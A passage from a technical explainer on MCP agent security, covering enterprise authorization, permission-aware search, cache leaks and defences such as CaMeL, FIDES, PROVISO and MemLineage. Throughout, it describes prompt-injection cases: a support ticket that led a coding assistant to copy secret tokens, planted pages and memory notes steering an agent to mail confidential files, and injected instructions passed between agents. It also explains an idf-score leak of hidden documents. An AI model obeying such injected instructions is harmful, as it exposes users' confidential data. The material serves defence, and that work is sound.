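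Under the ban, the new token could still carry either the store's own rights, which cover every file, or the analyst's. An OAuth extension called token exchange supports the second option. A server trades the user's token for a new one that names the user but works only at the next service.

### When the employer approves instead of the user

A firm with 200 employees and ten servers would need 2,000 separate approvals under the ordinary rules. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension, moves the decision to the firm's identity provider, the system through which employees already log in to their work applications. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange:

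1. The analyst logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the client a signed statement of who the analyst is.
2. The client asks the identity provider for access to the publisher's server.
3. The identity provider checks the firm's policy, for instance whether the analyst belongs to the equipment team. If the policy allows access, it signs a grant addressed to the publisher's authorization server. The extension calls this grant an ID-JAG.
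4. The publisher's authorization server verifies the signature and issues an ordinary access token.

The analyst never sees an approval page for the publisher. The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic's Claude applications and Visual Studio Code were the first hosts. Seven server operators, including Asana and Figma, supported it when the Model Context Protocol project announced the stable version.

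The firm gains one place to set policy and one record of who received access. An employee can't accidentally connect a personal account to a work tool, because nobody chooses an account. The firm can also refuse servers that an employee might have approved without reading the consent page.

But the employee no longer decides whether to connect each server. This matters little for the firm's own contracts, since that decision was never really the analyst's. It matters more for a mailbox, where the analyst may know of correspondence that an assistant shouldn't read. The announcement also presents connecting all of an employee's permitted servers at first login as an advantage. An analyst who only wanted the journal search might then also start with the document store, web search and mail, which together form Willison's lethal trifecta. An administrator can permit a server without connecting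 it to every conversation, and the two decisions are better made separately.

A user can keep access to a service after the identity provider revokes it, so Model Context Protocol's claim that revocation takes effect immediately in all clients is too strong. The identity provider can stop issuing grants at once, but the service's own authorization server still controls access tokens, as Atlassian explains. If that server issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and the firm dismisses the employee at 10:15, the token could still work at 10:45 unless the identity provider also notifies the service. Short-lived tokens keep this period brief.

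### From servers to documents

Once the assistant has a valid token for the document store, the store has to determine which documents the analyst may see. In the simplest arrangement, the store's server reads everything through one service account. The administrator sets up only one connection and one index, and overnight jobs can run without anyone logging in. But the server then has to apply every user's restrictions itself. If its code omits a check, a trainee who isn't allowed to see the salary files can retrieve them, because the service account has access to them.

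In July 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a coding assistant connected to a Supabase database. The researchers filed a customer support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When a developer asked the assistant to review recent tickets, it read a table of secret tokens and copied them into the ticket, where the customer could see them. The database's rules on who could read each row would have kept the customer out of that table, but the assistant's account bypassed them.

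Alternatively, the server can search with the user's own rights, so a mistake or an injected instruction can reach only what that user could already open. This is the better default for an assistant that answers one person at a time. However, the source system must be able to identify each user, and the approach exposes any careless permissions. An analyst may have access to thousands of files that nobody meant to share, but rarely come across them until an assistant quickly searches them all.

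### Filtering before and after ranking

A server that respects permissions can remove forbidden documents either before or after it ranks the results. Filtering afterwards is easy to add to an existing search engine, but it wastes results. Suppose the analyst may read a fifth of the collection and each result has the same independent chance of being readable:

| Results ranked before filtering | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Chance that at least ten are left |
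|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 50 | 10 | Almost 0% | 56% |
| 100 | 20 | Almost 0% | 99.8% |

The server can fetch more results to replace the ones the user may not read, but real permissions aren't spread randomly across topics. An engineer who searches for pumps would mostly find files they may read, while their search about a lawsuit might return 100 legal files that they may not. The assistant would then report that it had found no documents, even if the engineer was allowed to read the 101st result.

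Filtering results after the search can also leak information about the hidden documents. If the server reports "2 of 10 results shown", the analyst learns that eight hidden documents match the search. A curious employee could search for "Orrin P3 settlement", add the names of different hospitals, and discover from the counts which hospital is suing the firm's client without opening a file.

Rankings can leak the same information even if the server removes the count. Many keyword search engines give rare words more weight, using a formula such as

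idf(*t*) = ln(*N* / df(*t*))

where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and df(*t*) is the number that contain the word *t*. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents and an employee works out from the scores that "settlement" has a weight of 7.6. Then df = 100,000 / e^7.6 ≈ 50. If the employee can read only three documents containing the word, there must be about 47 hidden ones. Büttcher and Clarke described this kind of leak in 2005 for file searches on shared computers. Rounding or removing the scores makes the calculation harder, but an employee who can add documents may still learn something from how they rank.

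Filtering before ranking avoids the wasted results, and it closes the leak if the server also calculates word weights only from documents the user can read. However, it makes the search slower or more complicated. Many vector indexes find close matches by moving from one document to its neighbours, and a strict filter can remove so many of the connecting documents that the search misses good results. A firm with a few separate groups can keep an index for each one, but this becomes impractical when every document has its own list of readers.

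### Permissions that go out of date

The search index usually needs its own copy of each document's permissions to filter documents before ranking them. This copy can become outdated, just as its copy of the text can. Suppose the index updates every night at 02:00, and the equipment team restricts a complaint to three people at 09:00 on Monday. Until 02:00 on Tuesday, the assistant can still quote the complaint to anyone who could read it before the change.

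The delay depends partly on what the index stores. If it lists the individual users who may read each document, removing someone from the equipment team requires updating the index entry for every document the team can read. If it stores only "equipment team" and the server looks up the user's current teams during each search, the removal takes effect at once. A change to a document's own restrictions still doesn't take effect until the index is updated.

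A server can combine both kinds of filter. It uses the stored permissions to choose ten candidates, then checks with the source system whether the user may read each of them now. This is practical for ten documents but not for 100,000. The final check catches access that the firm has withdrawn, but the assistant will still miss documents that the user gained access to that morning, because the outdated index excludes them from the candidates. For hospital complaints, missing a document for a few hours is clearly less serious than showing one to someone who has lost access.

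None of this applies to copies that have already left the store. If the assistant saved a complaint in its notes last week, the analyst can probably still retrieve it from there after losing access to the original.

### Replies that reach the wrong user

A cache can bypass correct permissions. Suppose a gateway stores each reply under the tool's name and arguments. The analyst searches for battery complaints, and the gateway keeps the result. When a colleague in sales later runs the same search, the gateway returns the analyst's result without contacting the document store, so the store can't check whether the colleague has access. MCP's `private` setting forbids such sharing for documents that a client reads by address, but search results have no such setting.

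The gateway can prevent this by storing replies separately for each user. It must also discard them when the user's permissions change. Caches that match questions by meaning need particular care, because they may return one person's answer to another who asked a similar question.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. A bug in the library that connected ChatGPT to its cache could return one user's data to another. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

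The best-known leak through an MCP server involved Asana, which makes project-management software. Asana launched its server in May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug in its software could expose one organisation's data, such as tasks and projects, to users of the server in other organisations. It took the server offline and restored it on 17 June. About 1,000 customers were affected, and Asana said it had not been hacked. The company didn't publicly explain the mechanism in detail, so the case is evidence that the separation between customers failed, but it doesn't show whether a cache was responsible. A stricter login would not have helped, because the people who might have seen the data were legitimate users.

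### How servers authenticate in practice

Many servers don't apply the rules for access at all. The best measurement comes from Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, published in May 2026. They probed the internet and found 7,973 live remote servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
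| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.0% |

Bloomberry (2026) reports a similar result from early 2026. Among servers whose authentication method it could determine, 38.7% required none. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, found much less use of OAuth in October 2025. Of more than 5,200 open-source servers, 88% needed credentials, 53% used fixed secrets such as API keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer examined published code, which includes many local servers, and under the MCP specification local servers should not use its OAuth process. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OAuth spread quickly over the following months.

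Other scans mainly count how many servers strangers can reach. The security company Knostic found 1,862 in the summer of 2025. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them listed their tools without authentication, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Deficit*. Bitsight, which rates companies' security, found roughly 1,000 with no authorization controls in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). By 28 April 2026, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable services at 8,758 internet addresses. The three companies searched in different ways, so their counts don't show how fast the number of reachable servers grew.

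A server can be secure without authentication if it has nothing to protect, such as one that searches public recall notices, and the protocol allows this. But Zhou and colleagues found that some open servers could expose sensitive data, and Censys counted 687 services that advertised control over a computer system, such as running commands. Most of their operators probably didn't mean to give strangers that access.

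Censys also reports that 89.4% of the services used the protocol's March 2025 version, which predates the rule that binds each token to one server. This figure may overstate how outdated the services were. Under the older versions, a server normally replied with the version the client requested, so the figure could partly reflect the scanner's requests.

### The dispute over the July revision

The July 2026 revision removed the protocol's sessions, and some security specialists argue that it thereby left developers to do work that the protocol used to do. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, accept that the change ended the theft of session identifiers and stopped servers from sending users unexpected prompts. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for such systems, and they point to new places where a careless developer can go wrong:

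- The client returns handles, the strings that identify stored work. If a server uses predictable handles and doesn't check who sent them, one user can take over another's task.
- Anyone can write anything in a request's `_meta` block. A server that believes a field such as `"authenticated": true` gives access to whoever sends it.
- A gateway reads the tool's name in the header, while the server may read it in the message body. An attacker can put a permitted tool in one and a forbidden tool in the other.

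Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that a handle is now part of the text the model reads. An instruction hidden in a support ticket could therefore cause the model to reveal the handle. The old session identifier was sent in an HTTP header, which the model did not normally see.

The maintainers' case for the stateless design is mainly practical. Under the old design, every request in a session had to reach the same copy of a server, or all the copies had to share a record of the session. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as the main obstacle to running MCP at scale, even for tools that didn't need to store anything between requests. Model Context Protocol lists the stateless design among the changes that developers requested most often, and says a server can still store whatever it needs.

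The guidance also covers the critics' main example, a stolen handle. Servers that use authorization must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and they should store it with the user's identity, taken from the verified token. A stranger who steals the handle then can't use it, so Kale's title is too strong for a server that follows this advice. The earlier guidance gave developers much the same duty with session identifiers, so the revision shifted less responsibility to them than its critics suggest.

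Some of the criticism still applies, because linking a handle to a user is only recommended, and a server without authentication has no user to link it to. If about 40% of remote servers still lack authentication, a handle may be the only thing protecting the work stored on many of them. The official development kits could reduce the problem by making the link automatically, so that developers don't have to remember to do it.

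The changes to OAuth have been less controversial. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that they introduce no new ideas and mostly make long-established practice explicit. Tigera recommends adopting all of them but lists several gaps. A token identifies the host, so if 200 agents run in one host, the server can't distinguish them. When one agent asks another to make a call, the last server can identify only its immediate caller. The protocol doesn't require anyone to record why a call was allowed or to check whether it is reasonable. Tigera sells a product that fills these gaps, but they are real, and the firm would run into all of them if it had to investigate a leaked complaint.

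### An injected agent has valid tokens

Authorization shows that the analyst allowed the assistant to use a server. Dissanayaka observes that it can't show that the agent should have chosen to make a particular call, because the user approves once and the agent may then make hundreds of calls.

In the theft through the planted page about the Orrin P3, the assistant has valid tokens for both the document store and the mail server, and it finds only complaints that the analyst is allowed to read. Every check in the authorized call succeeds, and a central identity provider would also have approved both servers. The assistant might even gain more access by following the rules. If the injected instruction requires a scope the assistant lacks, the server will request it, and the analyst will see a genuine request from a trusted program.

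Narrow permissions limit the damage. An assistant whose token covers only equipment complaints can't fetch the salary files, and one that can draft email but not send it would leave any stolen files in the analyst's drafts folder. But the analyst asked for an email, so the assistant needs permission to send one, and an ordinary mail scope allows it to send to the attacker's address as well as the colleague's.

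## Limiting what retrieved content can cause an agent to do

The host receives every server's results and every call the model proposes, so it can check whether an address came from the analyst or from a web page, which a mail server can't do. Several research groups have built hosts on the assumption that a planted page will sometimes fool the model. In most of their designs, ordinary software decides whether to allow a call based on who could have influenced the call and who may see the data in it, so the software doesn't have to recognise hostile instructions.

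Information-flow control dates from the 1970s. Software that uses this method labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, updates the labels as the agent combines data, and checks them before each action.

### Integrity and permitted readers

A label has two parts. Integrity records who could have influenced the data, and in the simplest version it is either trusted or untrusted. The other part lists the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give rules for combining labels. A text made from several inputs has the lowest integrity among them, and only people who may read every input may read the text. If *I_i* is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, and *R_i* is the set of permitted readers, then

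I = min I_i, R = ∩ R_i

Before a consequential call, such as an email or a payment, the host applies two rules:

- Integrity rule: the choice of tool and all its arguments must be trusted.
- Reader rule: everyone who would receive the data must be a permitted reader.

If only the reader rule applied, an injected instruction could still trigger tool calls, but it couldn't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The integrity rule alone would prevent an attacker from making the assistant send a confidential file to an outsider, but it wouldn't stop the analyst from sending one.

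Suppose the analyst's colleague belongs to the equipment team, and the firm has decided to trust the regulator's signed notices. The labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Regulator's signed recall notice | Trusted | Anyone |
| The firm's test report | Trusted | Equipment team |
| Hospital complaint from the web form | Untrusted | Equipment team |
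| Page from the web search | Untrusted | Anyone |

The rules then give these results for four possible emails:

| Content | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the notice and the test report | The colleague, named in the request | Passes |
| The same summary | An address found on the web page | Fails both rules |
| The recall notice alone | An address found on the web page | Fails the integrity rule |
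| Summary that also uses the web page | The colleague, named in the request | Needs a decision |

Under the strict integrity rule, the host would block the last email because its text is untrusted, even though its recipient is trusted and may read everything in it. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser rule, which accepts untrusted text in the message if the choice of tool and the recipient are both trusted. The firm could adopt the looser rule for mail to its own staff and have the host ask the analyst about everything else.

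### What happens in an ordinary agent

These results depend on the host having a record of which data influenced each part of a call. An ordinary agent's host has no such record, because one model processes everything in a single context. Once the web page is in that context, the host has to treat every later call as untrusted, including an email to the colleague the analyst named.

Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, measured the effect on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

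| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks made the ordinary agent nearly useless in the Slack tasks. They didn't make it less useful in the travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools to run on untrusted data because those tools couldn't leak anything confidential. To make these checks practical elsewhere, a host has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

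### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti et al., builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the analyst's request, it might write:

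```python
pages = web_search("Orrin P3 infusion pump recall")
reports = search_store("Orrin P3 test report")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise in one page", pages, reports)
send_email(to="colleague@firm.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program and makes the calls. If a planted page contains an instruction to add a second recipient, the quarantined model may follow it, but its output can only go into `summary`. The program contains no second recipient and no call that fetches complaint files. Untrusted data can affect which of a program's existing branches runs but can't add new ones.

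A fixed plan isn't enough if a tool call's argument comes from untrusted data, for instance when the user asks the assistant to reply to the address on a page. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the policies as Python functions that examine each call, including its arguments and their tags, and allow or deny it.

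*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on these policy checks halved CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper also identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. A program that leaves a variable unchanged exactly when a secret is true can therefore reveal the secret through an email that depends on the variable. An attacker would first have to influence the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent, so this gap weakens the guarantee but is not easy to exploit.

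Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and used a proof-checking program to prove that its tracking rules are sound. It completed about as many of the same banking tasks as CaMeL running without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The team planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator never obeyed the instruction but copied a summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included an extra email to the attacker.

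The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The failure between agents therefore does occur, but it was rare in this test. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models.

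### FIDES: hiding only the data that would lower the label

FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. When a tool returns data that would lower the integrity of the context, the host stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted data stay visible, so if the search server labels each field, the model can see a result's date while the host hides the page's text.

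The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model summarise the contents, and the summary goes into a new variable with the same restrictions. If the model reads a variable directly, its context becomes untrusted and the host blocks most consequential calls from then on.

A quarantined model can also answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES can include the form in the label, and a policy may then let a yes-or-no answer guide a consequential call. A single yes or no can't contain an address or an instruction, but an attacker may still be able to choose which one the planner receives.

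With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without label checks. None succeeded with the checks on. Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that they believed AgentDojo had misjudged or that their policy permitted. With checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four environments, against 42% for the ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, largely because o1 made better use of variables.

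The zero depends partly on how the team chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A firm doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. If its administrator labels the document store as trusted, forgetting that it includes complaints from a public web form, FIDES will show those complaints to the planner and let it act on them.

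### PROVISO: a learned choice between two actions

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a principle similar to the looser integrity rule. The user or operator has to authorise the operation and its target, while outside content may supply other details. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice can provide the amount but can't redirect the money to account C.

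PROVISO enforces this with a small neural network rather than a fixed rule. It trains the network on examples of safe and unsafe outcomes, with inputs marked as trusted, external or part of a proposed action. Before the agent acts, the network compares the proposed action with an alternative, either a refusal or another way of doing the task. Blocking a call also has a downside, because the invoice stays unpaid.

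In the AgentDojo test, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PROVISO compared two complete attempts at each task:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 87.63% | 85.41% | 0.28% |
| SecAlign | 88.66% | 83.35% | 3.46% |
| BIPIA | 84.54% | 81.28% | 0.20% |
| Tool filter | 71.13% | 67.17% | 0.95% |

PROVISO has the best balance in this table, but the result is weak evidence for its main idea because outside content reached the network as part of the two attempts, without its own provenance marking. Both attempts also ran in a copy of the environment that the software could restore. A firm would need such a copy of its mail system, since it can't take back an email after comparing the outcomes.

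Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark and didn't test it against attacks adapted to it. That omission matters more for a learned defence than for a fixed rule. SecAlign also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively.

### MemLineage: labels that survive in memory

An instruction can get past all these checks if an agent saves it in its notes. Suppose the assistant reads the planted page in May and saves a note that pump reports also go to an outside reviewer. When it reads the note in June, the page is no longer in its context. A host that labels notes by author will trust the note because the assistant wrote it.

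Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, attach a signature to each note and record which earlier texts contributed to it. Every contribution has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new note receives

level(note) = max level(parent), over parents with w > τ

where τ is a threshold set by the operator. If the planted page contributed strongly to the May note, the note inherits the page's level, and the host refuses a sensitive action in June that relies on it. The assistant can still use the note to answer questions.

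In a scripted test with no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three types of memory attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also tested gpt-5.3-codex on a task in which a poisoned document became a note that the agent read in a later session. The model made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

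The software takes about 0.2 milliseconds to write a note and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight of them. The firm also has to estimate the weights. A simple method gives every text in the context a weight of 1, which takes almost no computation but marks too many notes as untrusted. A more precise method uses another model to estimate how much each text contributed, which adds a model call for every saved note.

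Weights can also let an attack through. If each summary's link to the previous one starts at 0.9 and weakens by 30% per step, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7^4 ≈ 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the warning disappears, and by default the software treats a note with no strong parent as trusted. This default is the permissive choice for security, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. Their strict mode refuses sensitive actions based on notes without a recorded parent, but it also blocked a harmless reminder that a user had saved directly.

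### What the test results allow

The four systems' results come from different tests:

| System | Test and model | Attack success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, five models | 0.2%, against 12.9% without it | Half the banking tasks when policy checks are on, in a separate test |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None, against 152 attacks on an ordinary agent | About 50% of tasks completed, against 84% for an ordinary agent without checks |
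| PROVISO | AgentDojo, Gemma 4 31B | 0.28%, against 3.46% with SecAlign | Two attempts at each task |
| MemLineage | Notes carried between sessions, gpt-5.3-codex | 0 of 20, against 5 of 20 without it | Under 1 ms per operation, plus any model that estimates weights |

Comparisons are fair within a row, except for CaMeL's cost, but not between rows. PROVISO's high completion rate may come mostly from a newer model, and its controller doesn't enforce the strict policies that kept FIDES from completing so many tasks. The systems also do different jobs, so a firm could use MemLineage for notes and CaMeL or FIDES for everything else.

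### Keeping untrusted reading and critical actions apart

Most firms can't rebuild their host around one of these designs, but they can use a cruder rule. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to give each tool a colour. A red tool exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and a blue tool performs a critical action that the firm wouldn't want an attacker to trigger. The host avoids using both colours in one session. Kellogg labelled about 200 tools with the help of a language model and suggests keeping each MCP tool's colour in its `_meta` field.

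For the analyst, web search is red and sending mail is blue. The document store is also red because of the web form. One session could research the pump and write the summary, and a fresh session could send it. But if the second session's model reads the summary, a hidden instruction in it can reach that model, as happened between the CaMeL agents. The host should attach the summary as a file without showing it to the model, or let the analyst send it.

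Two colours also don't record who may read what. A session with only the document store and the web search has no obvious blue tool, yet the assistant could put a line from a confidential complaint into a search query. If the firm therefore marks the web search as blue, the tool has both colours and no session can use it. A tool that runs arbitrary code is also hard to colour, because it can read files and contact outside servers. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers attacked a user by combining a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a code-execution tool.

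A host can tighten its checks partway through a session instead of banning the combination. Once a tool has returned outside text, the host marks the session as tainted and blocks any call that could send data out, unless the user approves it. This would preserve most of the analyst's workflow. The assistant could search freely, then ask before sending the email. If it had read confidential complaints, it would also have to ask before searching the web again.

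### Asking the user

MCP's consent principles rely heavily on the user, but the protocol can't make a host ask well or make the user read the question.

Costa and colleagues warn that repeated prompts cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit, but they didn't measure it. The nearest evidence is indirect. Customers hurried through the terms in Kadaboina's earlier system, and some of the dialogs that Huang and colleagues tested hid part of a tool call. Neither finding shows how often an analyst would miss a second recipient in an email they had just asked for.

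Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large firms want more information about tools than the current hints provide. Labels could help both groups by reducing the number of prompts. If the assistant makes ten searches and sends one email, a host that asks about every call shows 11 prompts. A host that asks only when a proposed email breaks a rule shows at most one, and it can state the reason, such as that the second address came from a web page. The analyst can judge that reason much more easily than a block of JSON.

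Approval works best when the user knows something the software doesn't, such as when the analyst knows whether the firm has an outside reviewer. But approving a summary based on an unknown web page doesn't make the summary's claims true, and the analyst asked for help partly to avoid reading the sources.

### When restrictive labels spread

Like the session labels in SEP-1913, these labels can only become more restrictive as work continues. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data is labeled "everything" and the labels are useless.

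Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without a language model. Agents divided tasks of 20 tool calls among themselves. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received such data was then labelled sensitive. The team measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or were run by an agent that had already received it. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing all work through a central orchestrator raised that share by about five percentage points over the ideal layout, while arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three points.

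Labels spread less when agents were directly linked, when there were more agents, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But 20 fully connected agents have 190 links to monitor, while five have ten. Even the ideal layout didn't prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax a label. The simulation counted restricted calls, not failed tasks, and real policies would allow many of those calls.

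Designers have tried to make labels more precise. FIDES and CaMeL hide data in variables so that one web page doesn't affect the whole context. Ouyang and Hou check each argument separately. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted data, a rule for the whole context blocked every action. Their rules for individual arguments blocked all the attacker's values but still allowed nine of the actions to be completed, sometimes by replacing a false recipient with one from a trusted bill.

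Another approach, used by the tracking system *NeuroTaint* in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), estimates which inputs influenced an output and ignores the labels of the rest. In its developers' test set, FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where untrusted data hadn't influenced the action, while NeuroTaint did so in one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases where data had affected only the choice of what to do next, while NeuroTaint missed three. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, the system the developers built the test for. Estimates of influence can also be wrong, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that makes fixed rules attractive.

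Firms can also relax labels openly. A program could remove names and other details from a complaint and then allow all staff to read it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that agents will remain impractical under strict labels unless there are safe, automated rules for relaxing them. Garby and colleagues make each increase in trust an explicit step in the program, so an auditor can find it later.

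### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

The analyst wants an assistant that changes its plan when it finds a recall notice. A plan written in advance can include a branch for a recall, but not for every unexpected finding. If a page explains that the fault affects only pumps with a certain battery, a good researcher would look up which batteries the firm's clients use, but the CaMeL program for this request doesn't include that search.

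Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the planner to see a tool's result before it can choose the next step. These tasks make up 5% of the workspace tasks but over 40% of those in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES deliberately blocks the resulting payment, though in practice the user may want to pay the bill.

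The designers' main answer is to pass the planner only a choice from a small, fixed set. The quarantined model could label a page as reporting a recall, a battery fault or neither, and the planner could have a next step ready for each label. This works when someone can list the useful answers beforehand. Otherwise, the host can ask the user to approve the new step, or apply looser rules to actions that do little harm. For example, the assistant could run any search suggested by retrieved content within the firm's own document store, where the worst result is a wasted search, but still need a trusted reason to send mail.

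### Wrong labels

All these rules assume the labels are correct. A server can label a stranger's page as trusted, or list too many readers for a confidential file, and a standard format such as SEP-1913 wouldn't prevent that. The host should therefore set its own label for each server and accept the server's labels only when they are stricter, unless the administrator has reason to trust that server's labels.

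Costa and colleagues suggest inferring labels where nobody has supplied them. For instance, an email's label could list its sender and recipients as its readers, though one of them may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues also mention marking a document as trusted after an injection classifier has cleared it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee. A host that did this would be only as secure as the classifier, and adaptive attacks usually get past such classifiers.

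### False content that breaks no rule

Suppose the planted page contains no instruction and only claims that the regulator has cleared the Orrin P3. In the CaMeL program, the quarantined model puts the claim into `summary`, and the email goes to the colleague as planned. Under the looser integrity rule, the host allows the email because the analyst chose the action and the recipient. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed only the text of an answer as successes, so the zero successes reported for FIDES don't cover this case.

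They acknowledge the problem with a similar example, in which an email contains instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They respond by applying the strict rule and requiring the message's text to be trusted as well. For the analyst, that would rule out every summary that used the open web, even one based on the nurse's accurate forum post.

The labels can still help if the host uses them in the email itself. The assistant could base its conclusion about the pump's safety on the regulator's notice and the firm's test report, then list what it found on the web in a separate section marked unconfirmed. The colleague would see the false claim there, next to a recall notice that contradicts it.
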